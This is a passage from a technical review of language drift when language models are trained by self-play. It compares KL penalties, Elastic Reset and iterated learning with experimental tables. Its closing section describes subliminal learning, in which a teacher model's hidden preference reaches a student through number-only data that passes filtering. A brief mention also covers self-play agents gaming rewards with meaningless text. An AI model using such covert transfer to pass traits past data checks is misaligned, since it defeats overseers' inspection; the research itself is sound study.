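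They show results for only one weight and report that other values did no better. The larger limitation is the reference model. The KL penalty in common use compares the agent with its own pretrained version, which would see the same French sentence. Their reference is a caption model, which never sees the French, so it gives a fluent caption the same score whether or not the translation is correct.

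This may also explain why the entropy bonus did so much harm. People translate a French sentence in only a few ways, but captions in general vary enormously. The full penalty is lowest when the sender's output for every French sentence is as varied as captions in general, which would mean ignoring the French. If Q were the pretrained sender, the penalty would be lowest at the pretrained translations, and the entropy bonus would not push the output to be more varied than they were. The experiment is therefore fair evidence about fluency rewards, but it provides little evidence about KL penalties as developers now use them.

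### What people understood

In the image game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the KL penalty measures how far the sender is from its pretrained version, a captioning model. The table compares a sender trained with this penalty to one trained with their S2P-style summed loss, and to other senders, on the harder image pairs.

| Sender | Success with its partner | Success with people | Log-probability of messages |
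|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained captioning model | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward only | 82% | 62% | −442 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Summed loss, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Summed loss, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Reranker, product of experts | 92% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Reranker, noisy channel | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

The KL penalty restored most of the lost fluency and some of the lost success with people. The summed loss did far better than the KL penalty with the partner and about as well with people. Each figure for people comes from 400 judgments, so chance would shift it by about two points and could explain the gap between 69% and 71%. Both methods left the sender less useful to people than the captioning model was before reward training.

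The two rerankers did better. Both freeze the captioning model, sample 20 captions from it, and use the reward to train a separate component that picks one. The noisy-channel version estimates which image a listener would choose on hearing each caption and combines that with the caption's probability. It scored 86%, the only result in the table significantly better than the captioning model's 78%.

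Choosing among 20 samples limits drift automatically. A caption can't become more than 20 times as probable as it was under the captioning model, so KL(P‖Q) can't exceed log 20, or about 3.0, however strong the reward. But the chooser can pick only from the samples it is given, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to do poorly with a general language model, whose samples may have little to do with the task.

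Even a tight limit on KL doesn't prevent pragmatic drift, in which a sender and its partner attach an extra meaning to an ordinary sentence. To isolate this drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had a reranker choose among captions that people had written for the target image. When the reward trained only the reranker, the sender succeeded 88% of the time with its partner and 92% of the time with people. When the reward also changed the image-processing networks of both agents, success with the partner rose to 96% and success with people fell to 88%. Every message was a true English sentence. If five captions are equally probable, always choosing one of them gives a KL of log 5, or 1.61, whether the choice helps a human listener or only the partner.

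### Resetting the weights instead

Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed Elastic Reset as an alternative that leaves the training objective almost unchanged. During reward training, the algorithm keeps a running average of the model's weights. After every update, with a decay setting η such as 0.99, it computes

average ← η · average + (1 − η) · current weights

At long intervals, Elastic Reset replaces the current model with a moving average of its weights, and then replaces the average with the pretrained model. SIL was one inspiration for it. Both methods train on the game for a while and then return to something closer to the earlier model, but Elastic Reset does this by copying weights, with no imitation phase. Storing the average also takes no extra GPU memory, whereas SIL needs to keep a second copy of each agent on the GPU.

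They tested it on the translation game with transformers, over 50,000 updates with resets every 23,000. Like Lee and colleagues, they used an outside language model as the reference for the KL penalty, this time trained on the English side of the TED talks, with β = 0.05. The pretrained sender's English BLEU was 36.2.

| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 33.2 | 29.6 |
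| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| S2P | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Reset sender to pretrained weights | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Reset sender to running average | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 33.0 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty preserved the German but recovered little of the English, and S2P did the reverse. Elastic Reset nearly matched the best score in each language. The KL penalty was slightly better than plain self-play, unlike in Lu and colleagues' test, but the two tests used different reference models, weights and gradient estimators.

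Resetting the sender to its pretrained weights also worked fairly well here, although Lu and colleagues had found that starting each student from the pretrained model made the task score level off. The receiver may explain the difference, because in this experiment it kept what it had learned when the sender was reset.

The timing slightly favors the resets, because the second one comes at step 46,000, only 4,000 steps before the final scores, which leaves the English little time to drift again. However, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared the best English each method reached at every level of German, and Elastic Reset did best there too.

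It is less clear why returning to the average recovers so much. With η = 0.99, the last 500 updates make up more than 99% of the average, but the drift built up over 23,000 updates. Part of the measured drift may come from noise in the weights that averaging removes. If so, the averaged model would produce better English than the current model without being much closer to the pretrained one.

Elastic Reset also worked on larger models. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete film reviews as positively as possible. The baseline was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty for diverging from the pretrained model. Larger penalties gave less drift for the same reward but slowed training, and results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. Elastic Reset matched the baseline's best results without a penalty and improved on them with a very small one.

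In another test, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer technical questions, with the same KL weight for both methods. PPO raised the reward by 0.81 and Elastic Reset by 0.96. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in training by either method, the starting model solved 11.0% at the first attempt. It solved 7.8% after PPO and 11.0% after Elastic Reset. The KL penalty alone therefore did not prevent PPO from reducing the model's programming ability.

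### KL penalties in current training

The usual training objective for a language model is now

maximise E[R] − β · KL(P‖Q)

where Q is the frozen reference model. The exact divergence is a sum over every possible text, so developers estimate it from the texts the model generates. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that the way they do this can decide whether training works at all. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with several versions of the penalty.

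The simplest estimate of the KL penalty is log(P(m)/Q(m)) for each generated text m. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and training was stable. Adding it to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model, and training became unstable at several penalty weights. A second estimate varies less from sample to sample but gives a biased gradient in both places. Training was stable with this estimate in the loss, where the popular algorithm GRPO puts it, but collapsed when it was subtracted from the reward.

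These results are another reason to interpret Lu and colleagues' test cautiously. The same penalty can succeed or fail depending on how its gradient reaches the model, and the Gumbel estimator they used is biased.

Developers also use the KL penalty in self-play between language models. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one 3-billion-parameter Llama model both write instructions, as Challenger, and answer them, as Solver. A separate reward model scored the answers, and the Challenger earned more when the Solver scored lower. Training penalized both roles for KL divergence from the starting model. They consider this penalty pivotal because it keeps the Challenger from defeating the Solver with meaningless text.

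The penalty was not always enough. In some experiments play degenerated, and with one reward model the Solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues then had the frozen model score each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and the answer useful, and added the score to both players' rewards. They found that this let them continue training more or less indefinitely. The score has much the same purpose as the picture reward in the translation game, since it measures content, which distance from a reference model can't measure.

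Some developers also apply the penalty to supervised training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) adds a reverse KL term to the loss on new examples, so that the model learns from them while staying close to its earlier version. The loss therefore combines a forward divergence from the new data with a reverse divergence from the old model.

### How much reward a given KL allows

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the largest gain in reward that a KL penalty permits. Let Q be the starting model, r(m) the reward for message m, and λ the weight of the penalty. The best possible agent is

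P(m) = Q(m) · exp(r(m)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two messages with the same reward keep the ratio they had under Q. This is how a KL penalty counters private conventions when the reward can't tell them from English, because the wording that the pretrained model preferred stays ahead.

The gain in reward follows in a few steps. Dividing by Q(m) and taking logs gives

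log( P(m)/Q(m) ) = r(m)/λ − log Z

Averaged over P, the left side is KL(P‖Q). Averaged over Q, it is −KL(Q‖P). Subtracting the second average from the first removes log Z, and multiplying by λ leaves

E_P[r] − E_Q[r] = λ · ( KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) )

So the best achievable gain depends on the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, called the Jeffreys divergence. In the two-word example, suppose the rarer word earns a reward of 1 and the common word earns 0. With λ = 0.455, the best agent uses both words equally often. Its average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4, which equals 0.455 × (0.511 + 0.368). Earlier work gave only an upper bound on this gain, proportional to the square root of KL(P‖Q).

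Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate this limit from the starting model's outputs before any training. They compared existing methods with the limit on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that learns to answer harmful requests safely. Best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit at every level of KL. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

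Some of the apparent trade-off between reward and drift therefore comes from the training algorithm. The rerankers in the image game, which resemble best-of-N with N = 20, were the best senders. But with best-of-N, the model has to generate N answers every time someone uses it.

The theory assumes a fixed reward, but in self-play with a learning partner the reward changes. In the translation game, for example, the receiver that determines the sender's reward is also training. As the receiver learns a private convention, messages that use it get more reward, so a penalty that was strong enough early in training may become too weak. Lazaridou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their sender, trained with a KL penalty, had a 75% success rate with people when its training partner had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed, compared with 69% when the partner learned alongside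 it.

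## Why should passing a language from learner to learner remove private conventions?

Without a KL penalty, SIL has to rely on the student's imitation of the teacher to protect against language drift. Linguists' simulations, mathematical work and experiments on iterated learning give reason to expect that imitation will help. Guo and colleagues based their ten-generation experiment with language models on the same theory.

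A language changes as it passes from learner to learner because each learner sees only a sample of it and because some languages are easier for learners to adopt than others. Either effect could remove a private convention, but only the second can favor English over an equally regular code.

### What survives a small sample

Kirby (2001), in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, simulated a language being passed down over many generations. The language began as an unstructured set of signals and changed a great deal, even though nothing in the simulation rewarded agents for communicating well.

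In simulations of iterated learning, each learner sees signals for only some meanings and has to guess the rest. This is the original form of the learning bottleneck. Kirby (2017) explains in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* that an arbitrary pairing of a meaning and a signal reaches the next learner only if that learner happens to see it. A rule can be passed on through a few examples, because the learner can apply it to meanings it has never seen expressed. For example, people can understand "cyan pentagon" without having seen the phrase before.

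Exceptions can survive if they are common enough. The ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses, and Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths explain in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* that learners hear such verbs often enough to pick up each exception. By the same logic, the bottleneck would do little to remove a private convention for a common word.

Passing a language from learner to learner also can't supply the right word by itself. A student that never sees the teacher use "punk" for "child" has no reason to adopt "punk", but it can't work out "child" from the rules of English either, so it has to know that word already.

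### Chains of people

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, replaced the simulated learners with people. Their 27 pictures combined three shapes, three colors and three kinds of motion. The first person in a chain learned randomly generated words for 14 of the pictures, then typed a word for each of the 27. The next person learned from 14 of those answers, and so on for ten people. Participants thought they were copying an alien language as well as they could.

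An arbitrary word for a single picture has a 52% chance of being among the 14 examples that the next person sees, and about a 1 in 700 chance of being seen by ten people in a row. A word that covers all nine spiraling pictures would be missing from those examples only about once in 6,500 times.

The first experiment had four chains, each starting with 27 different words. They ended with 2, 4, 5 and 4 words. The average error in copying the previous person's words, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.75. Some later participants reproduced all 27 answers perfectly, although they had seen only 14 of them. In one chain, participants came to call everything that moved horizontally "tuge" and everything that spiraled "poi", but used different words for bouncing objects of different shapes.

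These languages were easy to learn but not very useful, since many pictures shared a word. In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues removed this ambiguity from the training data by showing the next person only one picture for any word that applied to several. The four chains now ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 words, and the copying error still fell, by 0.43. By the ninth person in one chain, nearly every word consisted of a part for color, a part for shape and a part for motion.

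Transmission alone therefore favors languages that are easy to learn, and something else has to keep the meanings of words distinct. In SIL, the game's reward does this, because ambiguous words lower it.

The experiments also show the limit of the bottleneck as a remedy for drift. The evolved languages were regular, but no outsider could have understood them. In the Lewis game, a sender that always swaps words 21 and 22 uses a code just as regular as the target language, so nothing in a small sample would lead the next learner to undo the swap.

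*Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (2014), a review by Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, describes games in which one person drew a concept and another had to identify it. When the same two people played repeatedly, their drawings shrank to simple symbols that meant something only to that pair. Drawings passed along a chain of newcomers became more complex and looked more like the things they stood for. Groups of eight who rotated partners also ended up with simple drawings, but outsiders found them easier to understand than those of fixed pairs.

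This is good evidence that new learners work against private conventions. The newcomers probably managed it because they all knew what the things looked like, which they had not learned from the chain.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens to a chain in the long run. In their model, every learner starts with the same prior, which gives each possible language h a probability before the learner has heard anything. The prior includes whatever makes one language easier to adopt than another. The learner hears some utterances d from its teacher and updates the prior by Bayes' rule:

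P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

The learner picks one language at random from the resulting posterior and uses it to produce utterances for the next learner. Each learner's language depends only on its teacher's language, so the sequence of languages is a Markov chain.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that the distribution of languages in the chain converges to the prior, whatever the first language was. Suppose a teacher's language is drawn from the prior. Then language h and utterances d occur together with probability P(d | h) · P(h). The pupil hears d with probability P(d) and picks h with probability P(h | d), and by Bayes' rule their product is again P(d | h) · P(h). The pupil's language therefore follows the prior as well. If every language can eventually give rise to every other, the prior is normally the only distribution that reproduces itself in this way, and the chain approaches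 it from any starting language.

In a small example of how passing a language from learner to learner affects a private convention, one meaning has two possible forms, a regular one with prior 0.9 and a private one with prior 0.1. Each speaker uses its own form 80% of the time and the other form 20% of the time, and each pupil hears one utterance.

If the teacher speaks the private form, the pupil hears it with probability 0.8. Its posterior for the regular form is then

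0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

A pupil whose teacher uses the private form hears that form with probability 0.8, and the posterior probability of the regular form is then 0.69. With probability 0.2 the pupil hears the regular form instead, and the posterior is 0.97. The pupil therefore adopts the regular form with probability 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.75. If the teacher uses the regular form, the pupil adopts the private form with probability 0.08.

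In the long run, switches in the two directions have to balance. If a is the probability of switching to the regular form and b the probability of switching away from it, the regular form's share is

a / (a + b) = 0.748 / (0.748 + 0.083) = 0.9

which is its prior. The distance from 0.9 shrinks in each generation by the factor 1 − a − b, here 0.17. A chain that starts with the private form has a 75% chance of using the regular form after one generation, 87% after two and 90% after three.

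| Utterances each pupil hears | Chance of switching to the regular form | Chance of switching to the private form | Generations until the regular form reaches 80% | Long-run share of the regular form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.008 | 28 | 0.9 |

Pupils who hear more utterances can identify the teacher's form more reliably, so they switch forms less often in both directions. The bottleneck, which mattered so much in the simulations, therefore affects how fast the language changes here but not where it ends up.

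The private form also keeps coming back. With one utterance per pupil, a chain uses the regular form for about 12 generations on average, then switches to the private form for one or two.

There is some evidence that real learners pull a chain toward their prior. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) tested this with people learning the relationship between two quantities. As Chazelle and Wang describe it in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, the first person saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next person. After nine people, the points followed a rising line. Similarly, the 2014 review reports that when zebra finches passed an abnormal song from tutor to pupil, it soon returned to the song of wild birds. The finch result is more encouraging for SIL because the finches had a strong prior for the natural form.

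The proof requires all learners to share the same prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a modeling paper on language change, cites work on chains of learners with different biases, in which the stronger biases prevailed.

### Learners who pick the most probable language

Dowman and colleagues traced the disagreement between the simulations and the proof to how a learner chooses a language. Griffiths and Kalish's learner samples from its posterior, so it sometimes picks an unlikely language. A learner could instead always pick the language with the highest posterior probability.

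In the two-form example with one utterance, such a learner always picks the regular form, because its posterior for that form is at least 0.69 whatever it hears. The private form therefore disappears after one generation and never returns. With three utterances, the learner picks the private form only if it hears that form all three times. This happens 51% of the time with a private-form teacher and 0.8% of the time with a regular-form teacher, so the regular form's long-run share is 98%. Any prior for the regular form between about 0.80 and 0.98 would lead to the same choices and the same long-run share.

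With ten utterances the share is 84%, which is below the prior. The learner has so much data that its prior matters only when it hears each form exactly five times. Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in their two-language example, where a wide range of priors led to the same end point, which depended on how noisy the speakers were and how much the languages overlapped.

Dowman and colleagues showed how strongly passing a language from learner to learner can magnify a weak preference. Their languages had four meanings, each assigned to one of four classes, much as verbs belong to groups with different endings. A language was fully regular if all four meanings shared a class. The learners' prior made any one fully regular language only 1.7 times as probable as one with four different classes, and all the fully regular languages together had 2.3% of the prior probability. When learners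 picked the most probable language, the long-run share of fully regular languages was 58% if each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three.

If students behave this way, even a weak preference for English in the pretrained model could be enough to remove private conventions, and a tighter bottleneck would strengthen the effect. SIL probably resembles this case more than the sampling one. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted as picking the most probable hypothesis, and SIL's teacher labels each scenario with its most probable words. But the process would also exaggerate other preferences, such as one for common words over rarer ones.

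Labels without noise also have a drawback, since they can preserve private conventions. If every speaker in the example used only its own form, and learners knew this, one utterance would show a learner which form its teacher used, and every later learner in the chain would copy that form. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a language that a chain never leaves once it enters. Both forms would be sinks, so a private convention that reached the labels would last as long as English.

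### Can English survive the chain?

A chain of learners can forget the language it started with, which is a problem if the goal is to preserve it. Chazelle and Wang imagine a speaker of Quenya, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien, teaching it to an English speaker, who teaches it to another English speaker, and so on. Eventually the learners will be teaching each other English.

In this account, English survives because the learners already favor it. Networks with random weights have no such bias. If they gave the Lewis game's 25 billion perfect codes equal prior probability and sampled from the posterior, the long-run probability of the target language would be 1 in 25 billion, however well the first learner spoke it. Lu and colleagues also worry that, because natural language is only partly compositional, a chain that favors regularity might replace it with a more regular language.

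Their reply relies on Chazelle and Wang, who proved that a chain can keep its starting language forever if later learners get slightly more training data than earlier ones. It is enough for learner t to hear

m = (4 / d²) · ln( n · t / (ε · p) )

utterances. Here n is the number of possible languages, p is the prior probability of the starting language, and ε is the acceptable risk that any learner in the whole chain ever departs from it. The distance d measures how easy it is to tell the starting language from its nearest rival. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no utterances in common.

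The proof uses the fact that a learner's chance of picking the wrong language falls exponentially with the amount of data. If the amount of data grows with the logarithm of t, the chance of an error at generation t falls like 1/t². These chances add up to a finite total, which the formula keeps below ε. With a fixed amount of data, the chance of an error is the same in every generation, so an error eventually happens.

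In the two-form example, d² is 0.36. The chain keeps the regular form forever with 95% probability if the first learner hears 43 utterances, the tenth 68, the hundredth 94 and the thousandth 119. If every learner hears only ten utterances, a chain of sampling learners abandons the regular form about once in 130 generations.

Lu and colleagues infer from this that SIL can stay close to its pretrained language if each student stays close to its teacher and the training data grow with the generations. They present the argument as an intuition that guided the design, not a proof, and there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

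The formula protects any starting language, including a private convention. Chazelle and Wang's chain contains no game, so the only source of change is imperfect learning. In SIL, the reward changes the teacher's language before every round of imitation, and a student that copies its teacher faithfully copies that change. More data therefore helps to preserve what the student already knew, but it also makes the student more likely to copy what the teacher has just invented. In the table above, pupils who hear ten utterances keep a private-form teacher's convention 93% of the time.

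SIL also fails the condition about growing data, because the number of imitation steps, k₂, is the same in every generation. Lu and colleagues say that increasing k₂ might do harm, because a student with few training scenarios would overfit them. They also point out that the theory assumes perfect Bayesian learners, which networks may not be.

The logarithm applies only when there is a finite list of possible languages. Chazelle and Wang prove that, in a simple case where languages vary continuously, the chain can endure if the data grow roughly in proportion to t, which requires far more data. A network's word probabilities also vary continuously, so this may be the more relevant case. Letting learners pick their teachers at random brought the requirement back to roughly the logarithm of t. Their *Iterated Learning in Dynamic Social Networks* (2019) likewise shows that a language can last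 indefinitely if the pattern of who learns from whom keeps changing. SIL can't use this solution because it has a single line of students.

That single line also departs from the theory because each generation's student in SIL starts from the previous student's weights. Chazelle and Wang remark that the experiments on transmission fail if one person plays all the learners in turn, because that person remembers the earlier rounds. SIL is close to this situation, so its students may retain both English and any private convention for much longer than the Markov chain result suggests.

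## Does that explanation hold for neural networks?

Experiments with trained networks support part of the explanation. Networks learn regular languages faster than irregular ones, and SIL's imitation step usually makes the English more probable under an outside language model. But blander writing would also raise that probability. Experiments with large language models also suggest that a student can absorb changes from its teacher that don't show in the teacher's messages.

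### The student's English compared with its teacher's

In the translation game, Lu and colleagues used the caption language model to compute the NLL of each teacher's messages and those of the student that had just imitated it. The student learns only from the teacher's messages, so a perfect copy would have the same NLL. In most generations, the student's NLL was lower. Lu and colleagues conclude that imitation makes the language more regular, as expected if it acts as a filter.

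A student that hasn't finished copying the teacher could give the same result. The student starts from the weights the teacher had before playing, and it takes 200 imitation steps after the teacher has taken 4,000 steps of play. Its English could therefore be partway between the English it started with and the teacher's drifted English, even if the network had no preference for regular language.

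But unfinished copying can't be the whole explanation, because SIL's NLL ended below the pretrained model's. If play always raised the NLL and imitation copied part of the rise, the NLL would have risen over the generations.

### Could the text just be blander?

A language model gives high probability to common words. Suppose it assigns an NLL of 12 to "a dog runs on the grass" and 17 to "a poodle runs on the grass". If the French sentence mentions a poodle, the first translation is worse but has the lower NLL. A student that trains briefly on greedy labels will probably learn "dog" before "poodle", because more of the labels contain "dog". The NLL of its output would then fall even if no private convention had disappeared.

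Several results fit this account. SIL's messages were more probable than the pretrained model's but no more accurate on English BLEU or picture retrieval. SIL also did poorly on RealNLL, which measures the probability the sender assigns to human translations. Guo and colleagues found that rare variants disappeared before common ones in ten-generation chains of language models, so repeated imitation can narrow a language even when the labels aren't greedy.

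Lu and colleagues compared word frequencies in the messages with those in human captions and report that SIL preserves the statistics of the language. But they left out words that occurred fewer than 50 times, and blander writing would show up first among rare words.

The Lewis game provides evidence against the bland-text account. Each word there is correct for exactly one fifth of the objects, so no message is a safe default, and a sender that always used the same five words would have a language score of about 20%. SIL had the highest language score of any method. In the translation game, SIL also had the highest German BLEU, which would be surprising if its English had lost much content, because a receiver cannot recover "Pudel" (poodle) from "dog".

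A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, in which the student may choose the most common of several equally good wordings. That would lower the NLL, leave BLEU and the task score unchanged, and make the varied translations that people write improbable under the student model. Lu and colleagues compared teacher and student only on NLL. Comparing English BLEU and picture retrieval before and after imitation would help distinguish a return to correct English from a shift toward common words.

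### Long imitation and the learning bottleneck

Lu and colleagues create the learning bottleneck by limiting the number of imitation steps, k₂, because a network that trains for long enough can memorize its teacher's messages. The theory also predicts that a student given too few steps will fail to learn the task, while one given too many will inherit all of its teacher's drift.

In the Lewis game, low values of k₂ did give poor results, but very high values did no harm. Lu and colleagues then trained the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, by minimizing KL(teacher‖student), instead of learning only the teacher's most probable word. With this change, the language score fell as k₂ increased, as the theory predicts.

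The earlier example of greedy labels suggests why. In that example, play lowers the probability of the correct word, 22, from 0.70 to 0.55 and raises that of the wrong word, 21, from 0.25 to 0.40.

| What the student imitates | Student after long imitation | Next teacher, if play shifts another 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | Close to 1 for word 22 | About 0.85 for word 22 |
| Full distribution | 0.55 for word 22, 0.40 for word 21 | 0.40 for word 22, 0.55 for word 21 |

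A student that copies the full distribution keeps every small shift, and the wrong word takes over in the second generation. With greedy labels, longer imitation erases the shift more thoroughly.

Lu and colleagues take the experiment to confirm that overfitting to the teacher weakens SIL's resistance to drift. It shows that an overly faithful copy drifts, but it also suggests that, in this game, the greedy labels do more of the filtering than the limit on imitation steps. This matters for the theory because taking the most probable word removes small changes of any kind, whether or not the resulting language is easier to learn. The sweep covered only the Lewis game, so a limit on steps may still matter in the translation game, where the labels contain thousands of different words.

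### Stopping SIL partway

Lu and colleagues also ran SIL for 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps of the translation game and then switched to plain self-play. In each case the language score began to fall sharply as soon as SIL stopped, while the task score kept improving.

So SIL doesn't make the sender resistant to drift after it ends, and a developer can't use it to prepare a sender for ordinary reward training. Lu and colleagues also conclude that drift doesn't come from an unstable starting point. After 60,000 steps the sender has probably learned much of the captions' vocabulary, yet it still drifts, so drift is not just a side effect of adapting to new material.

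The experiment provides little evidence about why SIL works, though. Removing a KL penalty or unfreezing a frozen sender would probably give the same pattern, since lifting any restraint on the sender allows drift to resume.

### Do networks learn regular languages faster?

Two studies of invented languages test this explanation directly. Both measure regularity by topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are. The correlation is 1 when similar objects always get similar messages and near 0 when messages are assigned at random.

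Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, found that new receivers learned a perfectly regular language much faster than irregular ones. They used 32 objects, each with one of eight colors and one of four shapes. The sender describes an object in two symbols, and the receiver picks it out of five. The regular language had one symbol for color and one for shape, and they made 100 irregular languages by shuffling its messages among the objects. The shuffled languages had an average similarity of 0.13.

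Li and Bowling then tested whether new learners make a language more regular. One sender played with 50 receivers in turn, each starting from random weights and training for 6,000 steps. In the comparison, a sender kept the same receiver for all 300,000 steps. Both setups succeeded about 97% of the time. Averaged over 1,000 runs, similarity rose to 0.59 with new receivers and fell to 0.51 with a single receiver, so the effect was modest.

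Ease of learning may not be the only cause. Each time a new receiver arrived, success dropped to 20%, the rate of random guessing. Li and Bowling's training objective included a bonus for varied messages, which had more influence when there was so little reward to earn, so the sender tried new messages. When they replaced ten receivers one at a time, success dropped only to about 82%, and similarity stayed at about 0.56. Replacing all ten at once brought similarity back to 0.59. SIL never gives the sender an untrained receiver, so this result supports SIL itself less than it supports the premise that regular languages are easier to learn.

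The experiment in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) is closer to SIL because its sender also learns by imitation. The game had 64 objects, each with two properties that could take eight values. Each generation began with a new sender and receiver with random weights. The sender learned to imitate the previous generation's messages, the receiver learned to interpret the sender, and the two then played the game together. The sender then wrote messages for the next generation. The researchers ran the experiment ten times, for 80 generations each.

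They first confirmed that both senders and receivers learn a regular language (similarity 1) faster than a shuffled one (similarity 0.21). They explain the advantage with a small language for blue and red boxes and circles. Suppose a sender learns that a blue circle is "ab". The update also makes "a" a more likely first letter for similar objects, such as a blue box. In a regular language, where "a" means blue, the blue box is "aa", so the update helps. In an irregular language where the blue box is "ba", the update makes the correct word less likely, and later examples have to undo it.

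They also found the effect that a filter needs. When a sender learned an irregular language, its own messages were at first more regular than the ones it was copying, and only later became as irregular as the originals. A sender that stops early therefore passes on a more regular language than it received. The number of imitation rounds had the effect one would expect:

| Imitation rounds per generation | Similarity over the last ten generations |
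|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.84 |

Here long imitation did reduce regularity, unlike in the greedy version of the Lewis game. This may be because Ren and colleagues sampled the messages used as labels from the sender's probabilities. Over many rounds, such labels expose the student to the whole distribution, much like the KL version of imitation that failed for Lu and colleagues.

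Regular languages also worked better on new objects. With eight objects held out of training, the agents succeeded on 85% of them when both agents started afresh each generation, compared with 14% when neither did. Starting only the sender afresh gave 60%, and starting only the receiver afresh gave 9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the sender's relearning, which SIL also relies on.

### Easy for which learner?

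Both studies used networks with random weights, whose only preference is for regularity, and even that preference depends on how their input is encoded. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), regular languages became dominant after several generations when networks received the numbers as a concatenated list or an image, but not when they received them in an encoding called a "bag".

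Chains can also magnify subtler preferences. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". Human quantifiers tend to be monotone. For example, if "at least three apples are red" is true, painting another apple red can't make it false, whereas "an even number of apples are red" can switch from true to false. Single networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily, and over 300 generations of ten networks each, monotone quantifiers emerged from random starting points.

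Large language models have many more preferences than these small networks. According to Guo and colleagues, Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that chains of language models steadily amplify their initial biases, provided that learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayesian inference. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that repeated transmission gradually adapts text to the models' preferences rather than people's. This helps SIL only to the extent that the pretrained model shares people's preferences. If the model overuses certain phrases, the chain should strengthen that habit as readily as it strengthens grammar.

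Guo and colleagues' experiments also show why a chain needs a task. Without filtering, regularity rose and then fell even when they started from artificially regular text, so the early rise wasn't just a cleanup of messy data. Regularity lasted only when a larger model scored the passages on tasks such as answering questions about them and the researchers kept the best 70%. Keeping a random 70% did not preserve it. The game's reward plays a similar role in SIL, but agents can also earn it with private conventions.

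### Changes that the messages don't show

The filtering account assumes that whatever the student learns is in the teacher's messages. Subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered in language models, gives a reason to doubt this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often says cats.

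Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student came from the same starting model. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues also proved that when the two start from the same weights, a small enough imitation step on any data can't make the student worse by the measure the teacher was trained on.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, illustrates this. Both start at 0. The numbers the model writes depend on u + v, and its fondness for cats depends on v alone. Training moves the teacher to u = 0.3 and v = 0.4, a total of 0.7. A student that also starts at 0 must reach the same total to imitate the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.35. The student has acquired most of the teacher's fondness for cats from data containing only numbers. In a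 student with different starting weights, other weights might control that fondness, and learning the numbers could leave it unchanged.

In SIL, the teacher begins as an exact copy of the student. A private convention could therefore pass from teacher to student through messages that never use it. None of these papers tests SIL, so this is an inference. The proof also covers only small steps, whereas SIL's teacher takes thousands of steps before the student imitates it. Useful changes would pass to the student in the same way, so the overall effect need not be harmful.

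Greedy labels may not prevent this transfer. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always chose its most probable number, but a preference for eagles transferred better with more random choices.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all of the student's weights. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. SIL trains all of the student's weights, so these results would make a leak less likely.

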